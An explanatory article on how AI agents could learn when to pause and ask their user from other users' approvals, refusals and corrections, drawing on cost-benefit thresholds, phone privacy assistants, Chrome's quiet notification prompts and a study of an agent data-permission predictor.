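# Setting an AI agent's stop-and-ask defaults from other users' interventions

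## What a stop-and-ask default is and what it could be learned from

A personal AI agent is a program that acts on its user's behalf by sending email, buying things, making appointments and passing the user's data to other services. A stop-and-ask default is a rule that determines which actions the agent must pause and ask the user about, and it applies until the user changes it. Suppose someone installs such an agent and, later that day, it is about to email a contract to an address outside her company. The agent commits a wrongful action if it sends the contract and she would have objected, and it asks a needless question if it stops and she would have said yes. It has no record of her, so it can't tell which mistake is more likely. But the company that runs the agent may have records from thousands of other users in the same situation, some of whom let the email go while others stopped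 it. Those records could supply a sensible rule for her first day, depending on what they contain.

### What each signal shows

An escalation history records when a user approved, refused, halted, reversed or corrected an agent's actions. These responses are evidence of different things. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes a general way to interpret them, worked out for robots, that treats whatever the person did as a choice from a set of options and considers what else the person could have done.

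Permission prompts usually offer only "allow" and "deny", so when a user refuses to let an agent send an email, the refusal shows only that not sending it seemed better at that moment. It doesn't show whether the problem was the recipient, the attachment or the wording. A halt, which stops an action already under way, provides about as little information. Jeon and colleagues treat switching a robot off as a choice between standing still from then on and carrying on as planned. The robot can infer that the person preferred stopping to continuing, but not what they wanted instead.

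The model also allows for human error. If stopping is better than continuing by an amount Δ, the person halts with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)), where β measures how reliably that person picks the better option. When β × Δ equals 2, for example, the person halts about 88% of the time. The probability depends only on the product of β and Δ, so a careless user with a lot at stake can leave the same log as a careful user with little at stake.

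A reversal, in which the user undoes an action afterwards, shows that they disliked the result enough to spend effort removing it. But reversals exist only for actions that someone can undo. Users often delete unwanted calendar entries, but they can't retrieve a contract emailed to a stranger, so reversals are rarest where mistakes do the most harm. Corrections, in which the user changes what the agent does and lets it continue, carry the most information, because the user chooses one change out of many possible ones. That choice shows how the action should change as well as that something was wrong with it.

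A large number of approvals is weaker evidence of what users want than it seems, because users who face too many prompts tend to grant too much. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) apply this finding from older permission research to agents. Silence is even weaker evidence. *MILE* (2025), a method for teaching robots from human takeovers, models a person's decision to step in as depending on the effort it takes and on what the person expects the robot to do next. An agent also can't tell from silence alone whether a user read an email it sent and was content, or was in a meeting when the email went out.

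It is also somewhat unclear which action a halt refers to. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) follows earlier work by Spencer and colleagues in treating the moment of intervention as the point where the robot's behaviour became unacceptable to that person. In *Q-OIL*, however, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) found that the robot's actions scored about the same when people took over as when they did not. Eight people had supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, for 24 runs in all, and the researchers scored each action against a well-trained reference policy. The takeovers differed in that progress had stalled or gone backwards over the preceding stretch. The corrections were often poor, and worse than human demonstrations of the same tasks.

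*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models this lag by assuming that a person steps in once accumulated error passes a personal threshold, and immediately only if a single error is serious enough. Under this model, a halt reflects both what the user dislikes and how patient they are. Someone who halts a shopping run at the payment page may be objecting to a seller that the agent picked six steps earlier, and a more patient user with the same objection might have let the purchase through. The paper studies robot arms, which are very different from email. The problem also mostly affects halts and corrections in the middle of long tasks, since a refusal at a prompt applies to one definite action.

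### When a question is worth its cost

Whether the agent should ask about the contract depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that the user objects, L the loss if the action is wrong, d the chance that asking catches the error, and c the cost of the interruption. If the agent goes ahead, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the user pays c for certain and still suffers the loss when the check fails, which comes to c + p × (1 − d) × L. Asking is the cheaper course when

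p × L × d > c.

Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that one user in ten would object to a calendar entry (p = 0.1), fixing it takes two dollars' worth of time, a question catches the error nine times in ten, and an interruption costs 50 cents. The expected saving from asking is 0.1 × $2 × 0.9 = $0.18, less than 50 cents, so the agent should make the entry without asking. Now suppose one user in fifty would object to a $2,000 bank transfer to a new payee, and a question catches the error eight times in ten. The expected saving is 0.02 × $2,000 × 0.8 = $32, so the agent should ask, even though an objection is one-fifth as likely as with the calendar entry.

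Asking is worthwhile when p is above c / (L × d). This break-even value is about 28% for the calendar entry and about one in 3,200 for the transfer. For the emailed contract, it is one in 320 if a misdirected copy costs $200 to put right and d is again 0.8. The agent could therefore reasonably send that email without asking only if the company's records showed that users very rarely object to such emails. Pooled records make the most difference when the stakes are moderate. For a routine reply to a supplier, where a mistake costs $10, the break-even is about 6%, so a 2% objection rate among other users would favor sending the reply without asking, while a 15% rate would favor asking first.

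The reasoning goes back to the 1990s. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Horvitz at Microsoft Research, described LookOut, a program that read incoming email and offered to open the calendar. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this and then did nothing, asked, or acted, whichever had the highest expected utility. The rule above keeps only the boundary between asking and acting. A classifier, trained at first on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability. The outcomes had default values that users could change, and users could also set the two thresholds directly. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) had described a similar division of work. Its mail and calendar agents computed a confidence in each prediction, while the user set a "tell-me" and a "do-it" threshold for each kind of action, perhaps higher for actions that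 are harder to reverse.

The same division suits records from other users. The refusal rate among people in a similar situation directly estimates p. The records are less informative about L, partly because the halting formula confounds stakes with carefulness, and partly because the loss depends on this contract and this user's circumstances. Frequent and laborious reversals do suggest that a kind of mistake is harmful, but the size of the loss can still differ between users. Suppose a property manager sends the same standard form all day, and a misdirected copy costs her $10 in apologies. If p is 2% for both her and the new user, the rule gives 16 cents for her and $3.20 for the new user, so the agent should ask only the new user.

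Risk tolerance, meaning the probability and size of the loss a person will accept in return for fewer interruptions, is even more personal. The formula treats a 1% chance of losing $10,000 the same as a certain loss of $100. Plenty of people don't, and would put up with many questions to avoid the large loss. Other people's refusals don't establish this user's risk tolerance.

### What an interruption costs

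The cost c includes waiting as well as attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that, when stuck, can keep searching for an answer or ask a human. Asking incurs a fee for submitting the question, a fee for the answer and a charge for each period spent waiting. For the same question, c is therefore higher when the user is asleep than when she is at her desk.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) built a scheduler that places checkpoints in a multi-step task to minimise the user's expected total time, given the agent's error rate and the time it takes to confirm, diagnose and redo steps. Then 48 participants supervised a simulated agent in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game, once with these intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks cut average time from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, or 13.54%,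 and 39 participants (81%) preferred them. Nearly all the gain came from tasks with early errors, where the checks saved about 29% of the time; when errors came late, the checks made the task 4.5% longer. Each confirmation also took 38% less time on average, because users only had to review the latest steps. So c depends partly on how the checks are designed, and well-placed questions can take little of the user's time.

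The scheduler measures only time, so a leaked contract counts the same as a wrong item in a shopping basket if both take equally long to redo. People also miss errors. In the eight-person study that preceded the experiment, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials, which is one reason to keep d below 1. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting from population averages for confirmation and diagnosis times and adjusting them as a user's own data comes in, but they did not test this.

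### Starting without a record

The new user's first day is a cold start, the term designers of recommendation systems use for the period when a system has little or no record of a new user. *Collaborative Interface Agents*, a 1994 paper from the MIT Media Lab, measured the length of this period using the real email of two graduate students, about 100 messages each over three days. Working alone, a new student's agent needed about 40 examples before it could consistently suggest what to do with a message. When it could consult the other student's agent, it made accurate and confident predictions from the start.

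This result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. The two students belonged to the same research group and filed messages from the same music mailing list in the same way, and a wrong prediction meant at most a misfiled or wrongly deleted message. Still, the number of examples matters, because a person who emails two contracts a month would need 20 months to supply 40.

Collaborative filtering predicts a person's choice from the choices of people who have made similar choices before. In the invented records below, the new user has answered three questions and has not yet been asked the fourth.

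| User | Accept a meeting | Buy something under $20 | Share location with a courier | Email a contract outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | approved | approved | refused | refused |
| Ben | approved | approved | approved | approved |
| Chloe | approved | refused | refused | refused |
| Dev | refused | approved | approved | approved |
| New user | approved | approved | refused | ? |

A pooled model, a single model for all users, would take the plain average of the last column. Two of the four answers are refusals, so p = 0.5. Collaborative filtering gives more weight to people who resemble the new user. She agrees with Ana on three answers, with Ben and Chloe on two each, and with Dev on one. With those counts as weights, the refusals total 3 + 2 = 5 and the approvals 2 + 1 = 3, so p rises to 5/8, or about 0.63. Real systems measure similarity more finely but work on the same principle.

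If the new user's row were empty, she could not be matched with anyone, and the agent could use only the plain average. The music and web-page recommenders that MIT News described in 1995 avoided this problem by surveying new users about some of their tastes before looking for their "nearest neighbors". An agent could do the same at set-up, but the user would have to answer a few questions before it had done anything useful.

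### Rules for a product and rules for a user

Few builders of agents have tried any of this. Michael and Roesner separate product-level rules, which apply to every user of an agent, from user-level rules, which can differ from person to person. Their example is a rule that blocks passport details from going to any website except those of recognised airlines. This rule would stop a traveller from booking through a small specialist agency, and it would still let the agent send passport details to airlines for a traveller who never wants them shared.

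The survey covered 21 proposed systems from 2024 to 2026 and excluded those that offered only product-level rules, so the sample leans towards designers who care about individual differences. Even so, five of the systems predict the rules from context alone, such as the user's request or the state of the task. Only one, a data-sharing predictor by Wu and colleagues, predicts them from users' past permission decisions.

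The five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried in May and June 2026 mostly relied on asking the user, and did so often. Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex and ChatGPT's chat mode all asked the user to make decisions at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that fell under a permission, and users could not grant it in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, by contrast, offered no permission settings for its remote browser and opened Gmail without asking.

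A default learned from other users would start as a product-level rule, since all new users would get much the same one. It could then become a user-level rule through partial pooling, which starts from the population's pattern and moves towards the individual's as their record grows. For that to work, users need a way to undo a decision. Two other systems in the survey already update their rules whenever a user allows or denies an action, and neither lets the user prevent or revert the update. Michael and Roesner object that this applies a single decision to all future circumstances. In a pooled system, a hasty decision would also slightly affect the defaults that new users get.

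## Phones and browsers that learned permission defaults from other people

Phone users faced a cold start before users of AI agents did. Liu, Andersen and colleagues estimated in *A Personalized Privacy Assistant for Mobile App Permissions* that an average user had 50 or more apps, many of which requested two or three permissions, so setting up a phone could take 100 or more decisions. Few people will make that many decisions carefully. From 2012 onwards, researchers tried to fill in the settings using other people's decisions, and Google still does something similar in Chrome.

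### A majority vote for each app

*ProtectMyPrivacy* (Agarwal and Hall, 2013) describes an iPhone add-on of the same name that the two released in February 2012. It had 90,621 users by December. It worked only on "jailbroken" phones, whose owners had removed Apple's limits on what software could run. When an app first tried to read the phone's identifier, location, contacts or music library, the add-on paused the app and asked the user to choose "Protect" or "Allow". If the user chose "Protect", the add-on sent the app false data, such as scrambled contacts.

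Users who agreed to share their decisions received recommendations in return. A server counted these decisions as votes for each app and type of data. It counted only people who had used the app for more than a week and had made decisions about more than ten other apps, partly to stop developers from voting for their own products. The server recommended protecting the data if at least 55% of the votes were for "Protect", and allowing access if 45% or fewer were. Otherwise, the user saw the ordinary prompt. For example, if 30 of 100 eligible users hid their location from a weather app, new users would get a recommendation to allow access.

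The server had recommendations for 97.1% of the 10,000 most popular apps, but for only 69.6% of all apps with at least five users. Of the 225,685 apps the system observed, 178,626 had fewer than ten users, too few for a meaningful vote. The same shortage would affect an agent whose users ask it for unusual things. Thousands of people might approve or refuse a calendar invitation, but few will have faced a request to send a particular kind of contract to a particular kind of recipient. A designer can merge such cases to get more votes, but people may want different things in the cases that are merged.

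Users accepted 1,297,614 of the 1,935,213 recommendations they saw, or 67.1%. Agarwal and Hall also tested whether heavy users would make better advisers. They picked 1,133 people, about 1% of the total, who had each made at least 364 decisions across at least 163 apps. For one week in December 2012, half of those running the newest version got recommendations based on these people's votes alone. Acceptance was almost the same, at 73.8% compared with 75% for the ordinary vote, over about 10,000 recommendations. A small group can evidently supply enough votes to run such a system. But the users had all jailbroken their phones and sought out a privacy tool, so their votes probably leaned further towards "Protect" than other iPhone owners' would have.

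A cut-off near 50% makes sense only if the two possible mistakes are about equally harmful, and here they weren't. A user who wrongly hid her contacts from an app could switch access back on in a few seconds. If she wrongly allowed access, the app could keep a copy of whatever it had read, as Agarwal and Hall acknowledge. Taking into account how likely and how harmful each mistake was would have meant recommending "Allow" for contacts only when a large majority of users allowed it, and being less strict about the music library.

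Votes also depend on what people know. Within weeks of the release, the developers of Flixster, a popular film-review app, complained that the add-on had wrongly flagged their app for reading users' contacts, because their own code review had found no such access. Agarwal and Hall found that an advertising library inside the app was reading the contacts and sending personal data back. If the app's makers didn't know this, its users could hardly have considered it when they voted.

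### Profiles of similar users

A single vote among all users gives everyone the same advice. Agarwal and Hall considered grouping people by how much they cared about privacy, but were unsure whether users would then accept more of the recommendations. Liu and colleagues believed people differ too much for any one set of defaults to be good. In *Follow My Recommendations* (2016), Liu, Andersen and colleagues tested an alternative on Android phones.

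Their personalized privacy assistant used a form of collaborative filtering that matched each new user to a group instead of to individual neighbours. To create the groups, called profiles, the researchers collected the permission settings of 84 Android users and grouped people who had made similar choices. A new user answered a few questions, and the assistant assigned her to the profile that best matched her answers. It then recommended the settings that people in that profile tended to choose, which she could accept or reject. When she later installed another app, the assistant recommended settings for that one too.

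Profiles can make a recommendation possible when users as a whole are evenly split. Suppose 100 people fall into two profiles of 50. In the cautious profile 45 people refuse to share their location with shopping apps, and in the relaxed profile 5 do. The refusal rate across all 100 is 50%, so ProtectMyPrivacy would have made no recommendation. Within the profiles, the rates are 90% and 10%, so the assistant can recommend refusing to cautious users and sharing to relaxed users. These recommendations suit 90% of people if the questions put everyone in the right profile. If the questions place only 80% of people correctly, a person placed in the cautious profile wants to refuse with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and about a quarter of the recommendations will be wrong.

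*Assistance, Please! Smartphone Users Prefer Help with Privacy Settings* (Schaffhauser, 2016) reports that participants in the field study adopted 79% of the recommendations. The assistant then sent them daily "nudges" to review and change their settings. Participants changed permissions that the recommendations hadn't covered, but they reversed only about one in twenty of the settings they had accepted. This follow-up is better evidence than an acceptance rate alone, because people who were willing to change other settings mostly left these as they were. It doesn't establish that profiles work better than ProtectMyPrivacy's votes. The two studies used different phones and participants, and presented their recommendations differently, so 79% and 67.1% aren't comparable.

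### Chrome's quieter prompts

Websites were asking Chrome users for permission too often. In March 2020, 74% of the permission prompts users saw were requests to send notifications. For *“Shhh...be quiet!” Reducing the Unwanted Interruptions of Notification Permission Prompts on Chrome* (2021), Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues analysed more than 800 million responses to these requests from over 300 million copies of the browser. Users granted 10% of the requests on desktop and 21% on Android.

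Refusals differed much more between the two, with the average Android user denying 54% of requests and the average desktop user 15%. On Android the prompt blocked the page until the user dealt with it, while desktop users could ignore it and keep browsing. Bilogrevic and colleagues think this mattered a good deal, though they couldn't separate its effect from that of other differences between phones and computers. A company that pools refusals from agents should expect an app that forces an answer to record more refusals than one that lets users ignore the question, even if both apps' users want the same things.

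The team designed a quieter prompt, which appeared as a crossed-out bell in the address bar on desktop computers and as a small bar that left the page usable on Android. The site could send notifications only if the user clicked the prompt and allowed them, so ignoring it had the same effect as refusing. In a 2019 trial on the test version of Chrome, random groups of users got one of several quiet designs on every site. Grants fell by 79% to 98%, depending on the design. Google could not reasonably show such prompts to everyone, so the team built two ways of choosing when to use them.

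In one approach, Google used other users' refusals to choose which sites would get a quiet notification prompt. It listed a site if the site had shown at least 1,000 prompts in 28 days and more than 49% of the people who either granted or denied the request had denied it. That share also had to be in the top 5% of all sites, and to stay there when Google repeated the calculation. The list had about 500 sites for desktop and 2,000 for Android. Only 14% of the sites overlapped, which suggests that refusals on one kind of device don't reliably predict refusals on the other. On a listed site, 70% of users saw the quiet prompt, with a message that most people block notifications from that site. The other 30% still saw the ordinary prompt, so that Google could tell if the site had improved.

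The other trigger used only the person's own record. If someone denied three prompts in a row within 28 days, on any sites, Chrome switched that person to quiet prompts on all sites.

A ten-day experiment in March 2020, with more than 40 million users, compared Chrome with both triggers against Chrome without them. Bilogrevic and colleagues report these average rates per user:

| Response to prompts | Desktop, ordinary only | Desktop, with quiet prompts | Android, ordinary only | Android, with quiet prompts |
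|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granted | 10% | 9.8% | 20.1% | 19.1% |
| Denied | 14.5% | 11.5% | 56.1% | 38.5% |
| Ignored | 39.6% | 44.4% | 4% | 20% |

Quiet prompts prevented about 18 denials for each grant lost on Android, and about 15 on desktop. These ratios somewhat understate the loss to websites. With every site weighted equally, the average grant rate on Android fell from 29.8% to 27.1%, a relative drop of about 9%.

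The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from other people's refusals. The listed sites accounted for only about 1% of prompts on Android and 3% on desktop, while the three-denial rule applied to 28% of Android users and 14% of desktop users. Most of the fall in denials therefore probably came from users' own histories. But Google also used pooled data to choose the three-denial threshold, by analysing how the rule would affect its users and websites.

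### How Chrome decides now

By 2023 Google had replaced the three-denial rule with a machine-learning model. *Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network trained on data from many users. Its inputs include the type of permission, how often the user has recently granted, denied, dismissed or ignored prompts, how many prompts the user has seen, and whether the user had just clicked or typed something. Everyone gets the same model, but its predictions vary with each user's history because it has learned what people with similar histories usually did next.

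The network couldn't help on a user's first day, however, because Chrome used it only after showing that user at least four ordinary prompts within 28 days. Until then, Chrome relied on the older, cruder site list and showed quiet prompts only on listed sites, unless the user turned them on everywhere.

In a sample of more than 20 million desktop prompts from June 2023, the network chose the prompt for 43% of notification requests and quietened 96% of those. That was about 41% of all notification requests, far more than the site list had reached. One weakness was that the network ignored which website was asking. Data from 15 popular sites, including news and social media, indicated that even people who often refuse elsewhere are more likely to grant permission there, so a user's general tendency to refuse can be a poor guide to a particular request.

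The current system does consider the website. Chromium's *Permissions Prediction Service*, documentation for the open-source project behind Chrome, describes a two-stage process for users who have turned on a setting that shares browsing data with Google. Models on the user's device can first rate how relevant the request is to the page. A model on Google's servers then combines that rating with the user's past responses and the site's address to predict whether the user will grant the request. If a grant is "very unlikely", Chrome shows the quiet prompt. Otherwise, or if the server returns no prediction, it shows the ordinary one. For users without the setting, Chrome uses a simpler model that runs on the device and needs at least four earlier prompts of the same type. Chrome also uses a separate list of abusive and disruptive sites.

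Google has also changed the ordinary prompt. Agarwal and Sartori (2026), in *Lighter notification prompts on Android*, announced that from version 155 Chrome on Android would move to a prompt that doesn't block the page and expires if the user does nothing. In October 2025 Archit Agarwal, in *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome*, announced that Chrome would also withdraw permissions users had already granted to sites that send many notifications to people who hardly engage with them. Chrome tells the user, who can restore the permission or turn the feature off. Buonomo, Li and Davawala (2026), in *The multi-layered defenses that harden Chrome against abusive notifications*, report that Google's measures against notification abuse cut notifications on Android by over 7 billion a day in 2026.

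### Agreement or deference

The designers of all three systems judged them partly by how often users went along with them. That measure doesn't distinguish a person who taps "accept" to get back to her app from one who has thought about the decision. Agarwal and Hall argue that their recommendations were mostly right, since users rejected only about 3% as incorrect. But users rejected another 14% for some other reason or without giving one.

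The comparison between heavy users and everyone else is hard to interpret for the same reason. For the phone's identifier, the two sets of recommendations matched for only 74.2% of apps, yet users accepted both sets at nearly the same rate overall. This would happen if people accepted whatever the phone suggested, or if both sets were wrong equally often. Showing some users the opposite recommendation would help separate these explanations, but it would mean deliberately giving people bad privacy advice.

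Chrome's 2019 trial came close to such a test. Google assigned people to the groups at random, so the groups should have been about equally keen on notifications. Yet at least 79% of grants disappeared when the prompt was easy to miss and doing nothing meant refusal. Some of those grants may have been unwanted, since Android users had to respond before they could read the page. Others were probably lost because people who would have liked notifications never saw the bell. In either case, the design determined most of the "yes" answers, which is a serious problem for anyone inferring preferences from them.

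It also affects the most impressive figure for Chrome's newer model. Harbach and colleagues counted a quiet prompt as correct if the user did not go on to grant the request, so a user who wanted notifications but missed the prompt counted as a success. By that measure the model was right 99% of the time. Quietening every prompt would have scored about 90% on desktop, where users granted only one request in ten even when the prompt was prominent. They also collected 13,109 survey responses from people looking at a page with a quiet prompt, and 51% had not noticed it. In the half of the survey that asked about it, 25% said they were very or extremely likely to allow the request, and only 40% had a useful idea of how to do so.

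The survey may exaggerate the problem. Only about 1.3% of the people who saw the invitation accepted it, and Harbach and colleagues point out that what people say about privacy often differs from what they do. Chrome deliberately shows the ordinary prompt for 15–30% of eligible requests even though the model predicts a refusal, and users' responses to those prompts would provide a better check. Google tuned the model to be right at least 95% of the time on ordinary prompts, which allows five times as many mistakes as the 99% figure implies. For an agent, asking a random sample of users the full question would serve the same purpose, as would reminders like those in the study by Liu and colleagues.

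Users seemed fairly comfortable with a default based on other people. In the survey, 18% felt at least moderately uneasy when told that Chrome had blocked a notification request because most people block it or because the site might be disruptive. When told that the reason was their own past choices, 30% did. The first explanation appeared only on the most widely refused or disruptive sites, so some of the difference may be due to the sites rather than the explanation. Uneasy users who gave a reason most often complained about a lack of control.

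### What a wrong guess costs

If Chrome wrongly quietens a prompt, the user misses some notifications until she clicks the bell and allows them. She loses little and has nothing to undo. An agent that wrongly pays an invoice or emails a contract may cause a loss she can't reverse. If it shares her data with another company, she can't take the data back.

The systems also have opposite defaults when they stop interrupting: Chrome in effect refuses a website's request for the user when it quiets the prompt, while an agent that skips a question goes ahead as if she had approved. The closest equivalent to a quiet prompt would be an agent that leaves an optional step undone, such as signing her up for a shop's mailing list, and shows a small note in case she wants it. Chrome's results support using other people's refusals in that way, but they are much weaker support for using other people's approvals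 to let an agent act without asking.

Suppose an agent applied Chrome's 95% standard in reverse and proceeded whenever the predicted chance of an objection was below 5%. That would be reasonable for the routine reply to a supplier, where asking is worthwhile only above about 6%. The threshold for the emailed contract is one in 320, so the agent would accept up to 16 times too much risk. The threshold for the $2,000 transfer to a new payee is one in 3,200, so it would accept up to 160 times too much.

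Rates that low are also hard to establish from records. If none of n users objected to an action, the true objection rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The company would need around 960 approvals in a row to justify sending the contract without asking, and around 9,600 for the transfer, all from comparable cases and from users who had read the question. Of the 225,685 apps in ProtectMyPrivacy's records, only about 560 had at least 1,000 users, and 41 had more than 10,000.

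## An agent permission predictor trained on 181 people

Chrome and the phone assistants dealt with a short, fixed list of permissions. An AI agent may request any data its user has, from a passport scan to a fitness goal, and a new task can produce a request that nobody listed in advance. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether other people's decisions could help predict a user's answers to such requests. This is the data-sharing predictor in Michael and Roesner's survey, and the most direct test so far of applying other users' decisions to an AI agent.

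The researchers recruited 205 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and dropped two who gave invalid responses. Participants imagined they were training a personal assistant of the future and worked through short fictional scenarios. In one, the user asks for last year's tax filing details, and a tax-management tool requests her Social Security number. The scenarios covered eight domains: entertainment, health and fitness, smart home, travel, shopping, work, social life and finance.

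Each participant answered 20 permission questions, each of which could involve several pieces of data. For each piece, they could say yes or no, and either make that answer permanent ("always share" or "never share") or add "ask me next time". Five questions included data the task didn't need, so the researchers could see how people respond when an agent makes mistakes.

The scenarios covered only data sharing, and no real data was shared, so the results are at best indirect evidence about purchases or emails. The researchers also asked participants about their privacy concerns at the start, and expected this to make them more careful.

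### Where people agreed

Wu and colleagues measured how much people disagreed about each type of data by taking the standard deviation of their answers, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The standard deviation is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 0.5 if people split evenly. The last column below shows the split that would produce each standard deviation.

| Type of data | Standard deviation | Approximate split |
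|---|---|---|
| Music listening history | 0.125 | 98 to 2 |
| Hobbies and interests | 0.178 | 97 to 3 |
| Test or diagnostic results | 0.244 | 94 to 6 |
| Social Security number | 0.475 | 66 to 34 |
| Passport documents | 0.485 | 62 to 38 |
| Travel itinerary | 0.486 | 62 to 38 |
| Account credentials | 0.498 | 55 to 45 |
| Employment details | 0.498 | 55 to 45 |

A single default for listening history would suit nearly all of these participants. For account credentials or employment details, any single default would be wrong for almost half of them, and the company would need something like the phone privacy profiles to do better. Sensitivity doesn't fully explain the pattern, since people largely agreed about test results but not about travel itineraries.

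Near-unanimity is also weaker evidence than it looks. Three groups of participants answered different sets of questions, so only about 60 to 70 people were asked about any one request. If none of 60 people objects, the true objection rate could still be about 5%, which is far too high for a mistake as serious as the misdirected contract.

People can also agree on a mistake. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time. A default learned from those answers would repeat the error for new users.

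### How the predictor works

One part of the predictor uses other users' decisions to predict a person's own. It starts from a table with a row for each person and a column for each request, meaning a type of data in a particular context. Each cell contains "allow" or "deny", or is blank if that person never faced that request, and this part of the predictor fills in the blanks. This method is called collaborative filtering, and the researchers used a version that He, Li and colleagues (2020) developed in *LightGCN* for recommending things such as books.

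LightGCN gives every person and every request a vector, which is a list of numbers, and links each person to the requests they have answered. It then updates the vectors in rounds, replacing each one with a weighted sum of the vectors it is linked to:

u(k+1) = Σ r(k) / √(n(u) × n(r))

r(k+1) = Σ u(k) / √(n(u) × n(r))

Here u(k) and r(k) are the vectors of a person and a request after k rounds, n(u) is the number of requests linked to the person, and n(r) is the number of people linked to the request. The upper formula sums over those requests, and the lower one sums over those people.

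After one round, a person's vector reflects the requests she answered. After two, it also reflects the other people who answered them, so their choices begin to affect the predictions for her. The square root stops the numbers from growing with each round and gives less weight to requests that many people have answered. For someone who has answered four requests, one that 25 people have answered gets a weight of 1/√(4 × 25) = 0.1, and one that 100 people have answered gets 0.05.

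The final vectors, U for the person and R for the request, are averages over all K rounds and the starting values:

U = [u(0) + u(1) + … + u(K)] / (K + 1), and likewise for R

score = U · R

The dot in the last formula means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. If U is (0.8, −0.2) and R is (0.5, 0.4), the score is 0.40 − 0.08 = 0.32. Training adjusts only the starting vectors, u(0) and r(0). A score above a cut-off counts as "allow" and a score below it as "deny". In He and colleagues' original version, a link records only that a person used an item. Wu and colleagues also include refusals in their table but give no separate formula for handling them.

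The other part of the predictor is a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini. Its prompt lists the user's own past decisions, each with the task, the tool, the type of data and her answer. It also includes her age range, education and gender, how much she uses and trusts AI, and how much she values privacy. The model returns "allow" or "deny" with a confidence score. Unlike the filter, it can predict her answer for a type of data that nobody in the study had been asked about.

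To combine the two, the researchers added the filter's most confident predictions to the language model's prompt as extra examples, such as a recommendation to deny the tax tool access to the Social Security number. They used only predictions in score ranges where both kinds of error were below 5%, which covered 35% of requests. Including all of the filter's predictions made the combined model less accurate.

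### Accuracy and coverage

Wu and colleagues kept only the "always share" and "never share" answers, from participants who had given such answers in at least five scenarios. That left 7,563 decisions by 181 people, of which 5,244 were to allow and 2,319 to deny. The researchers hid a fifth of the decisions at a time, trained the predictor on the rest and tested it on the hidden ones.

In the table, the false-allow rate is the share of denied requests that the model would have allowed, and the false-deny rate is the share of allowed requests that it would have denied. Coverage is the share of decisions that the model makes itself when it acts only on its most confident predictions.

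| Model | Accuracy on all decisions | False-allow rate | False-deny rate | Accuracy when confident | Coverage when confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 83.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 95.8% | 27.3% |
| Own history alone | 84.4% | 17.9% | 14.6% | 89.9% | 18.8% |
| Combined | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% | 94.4% | 25.9% |

Adding other people's decisions to a user's own history raised accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, about as much as accuracy varied between rounds of testing. The false-allow rate fell from 17.9% to 15.2%, which was also close to the usual variation. Other people's decisions therefore added little once the agent had a decent record of the user. The small number of people may be part of the reason, and the researchers expect the filter to improve with a larger and more diverse group.

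The filter did better when it could choose which requests to predict. Its confident predictions were right more often than the language model's, and it made more of them. But an agent relying on them would still have to refer 72.7% of requests to the user, and would be wrong on about 4.2% of the remainder. For the contract, asking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above about 0.3%. The confident predictions probably also include many easy cases. The combined model was right every time about hobbies and fitness goals, but only 59.1% of the time about payment details and 63.6% about employment details.

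The researchers seem to have chosen the filter's basic cut-off using the same decisions they scored it on. They set it where the two error rates were equal, and both are 16.7% in the results. The filter would probably do slightly worse on new decisions.

There is also some reason to doubt the language model's confidence scores. Wu and colleagues cite *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Pawitan and Holmes, 2024) as evidence that such scores are reliable, but Pawitan and Holmes report a strong tendency for models to overstate their confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a similar problem on multiple-choice questions. When models rated each of four options as though it were their own answer, their confidence added up to between 198% and 315%, instead of 100%. The scores were fairly accurate in the permission study, where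 predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90 were right 89.9% of the time. A company would still need to check this on its own users before using the scores to decide when an agent should ask.

With highly sensitive data, the combined model was usually too cautious. It predicted a refusal for 87.5% of the requests for payment details that people had allowed. If an agent asks the user whenever the model predicts a refusal, these errors lead to unnecessary questions, which are annoying but less harmful than leaking a card number. The model was more permissive in the social domain, where it would have allowed 23.3% of the requests that people had denied.

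### A user with no history

The figures above come from people whose other answers the model had already seen. Wu and colleagues imitated newer users by giving the combined model smaller portions of each person's history. For comparison, the last row below shows a rule that allows everything.

| Past queries in the prompt | Accuracy | False-allow rate | False-deny rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
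| 1–4 | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| 2–8 | 82.1% | 21.2% | 16.4% |
| 3–12 | 83.7% | 18.7% | 15.3% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |
| Always allow | 69.3% | 100% | 0% |

A rule that always allows sharing is right for 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions, so it is more accurate than the model with no history. But it would share all 2,319 pieces of data that people had said never to share, while the model would share only about 710 of them and wrongly refuse about 1,800 requests. The rule is more dangerous than the model, but it scores higher because accuracy weights both kinds of mistake equally.

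Weighing the harm of a wrongful action against the burden of a question gives a better comparison. Suppose the agent asks whenever the model predicts a refusal, and users always catch the error when asked. With no history, it would ask about 3,400 questions and prevent about 1,600 wrongful actions, which beats always allowing if a wrongful action is more than about 2.1 times as bad as a question. Asking about everything would take roughly 4,150 more questions and prevent the remaining 710 wrongful actions, which is worthwhile if a wrongful action is more than about 5.9 times as bad as a question.

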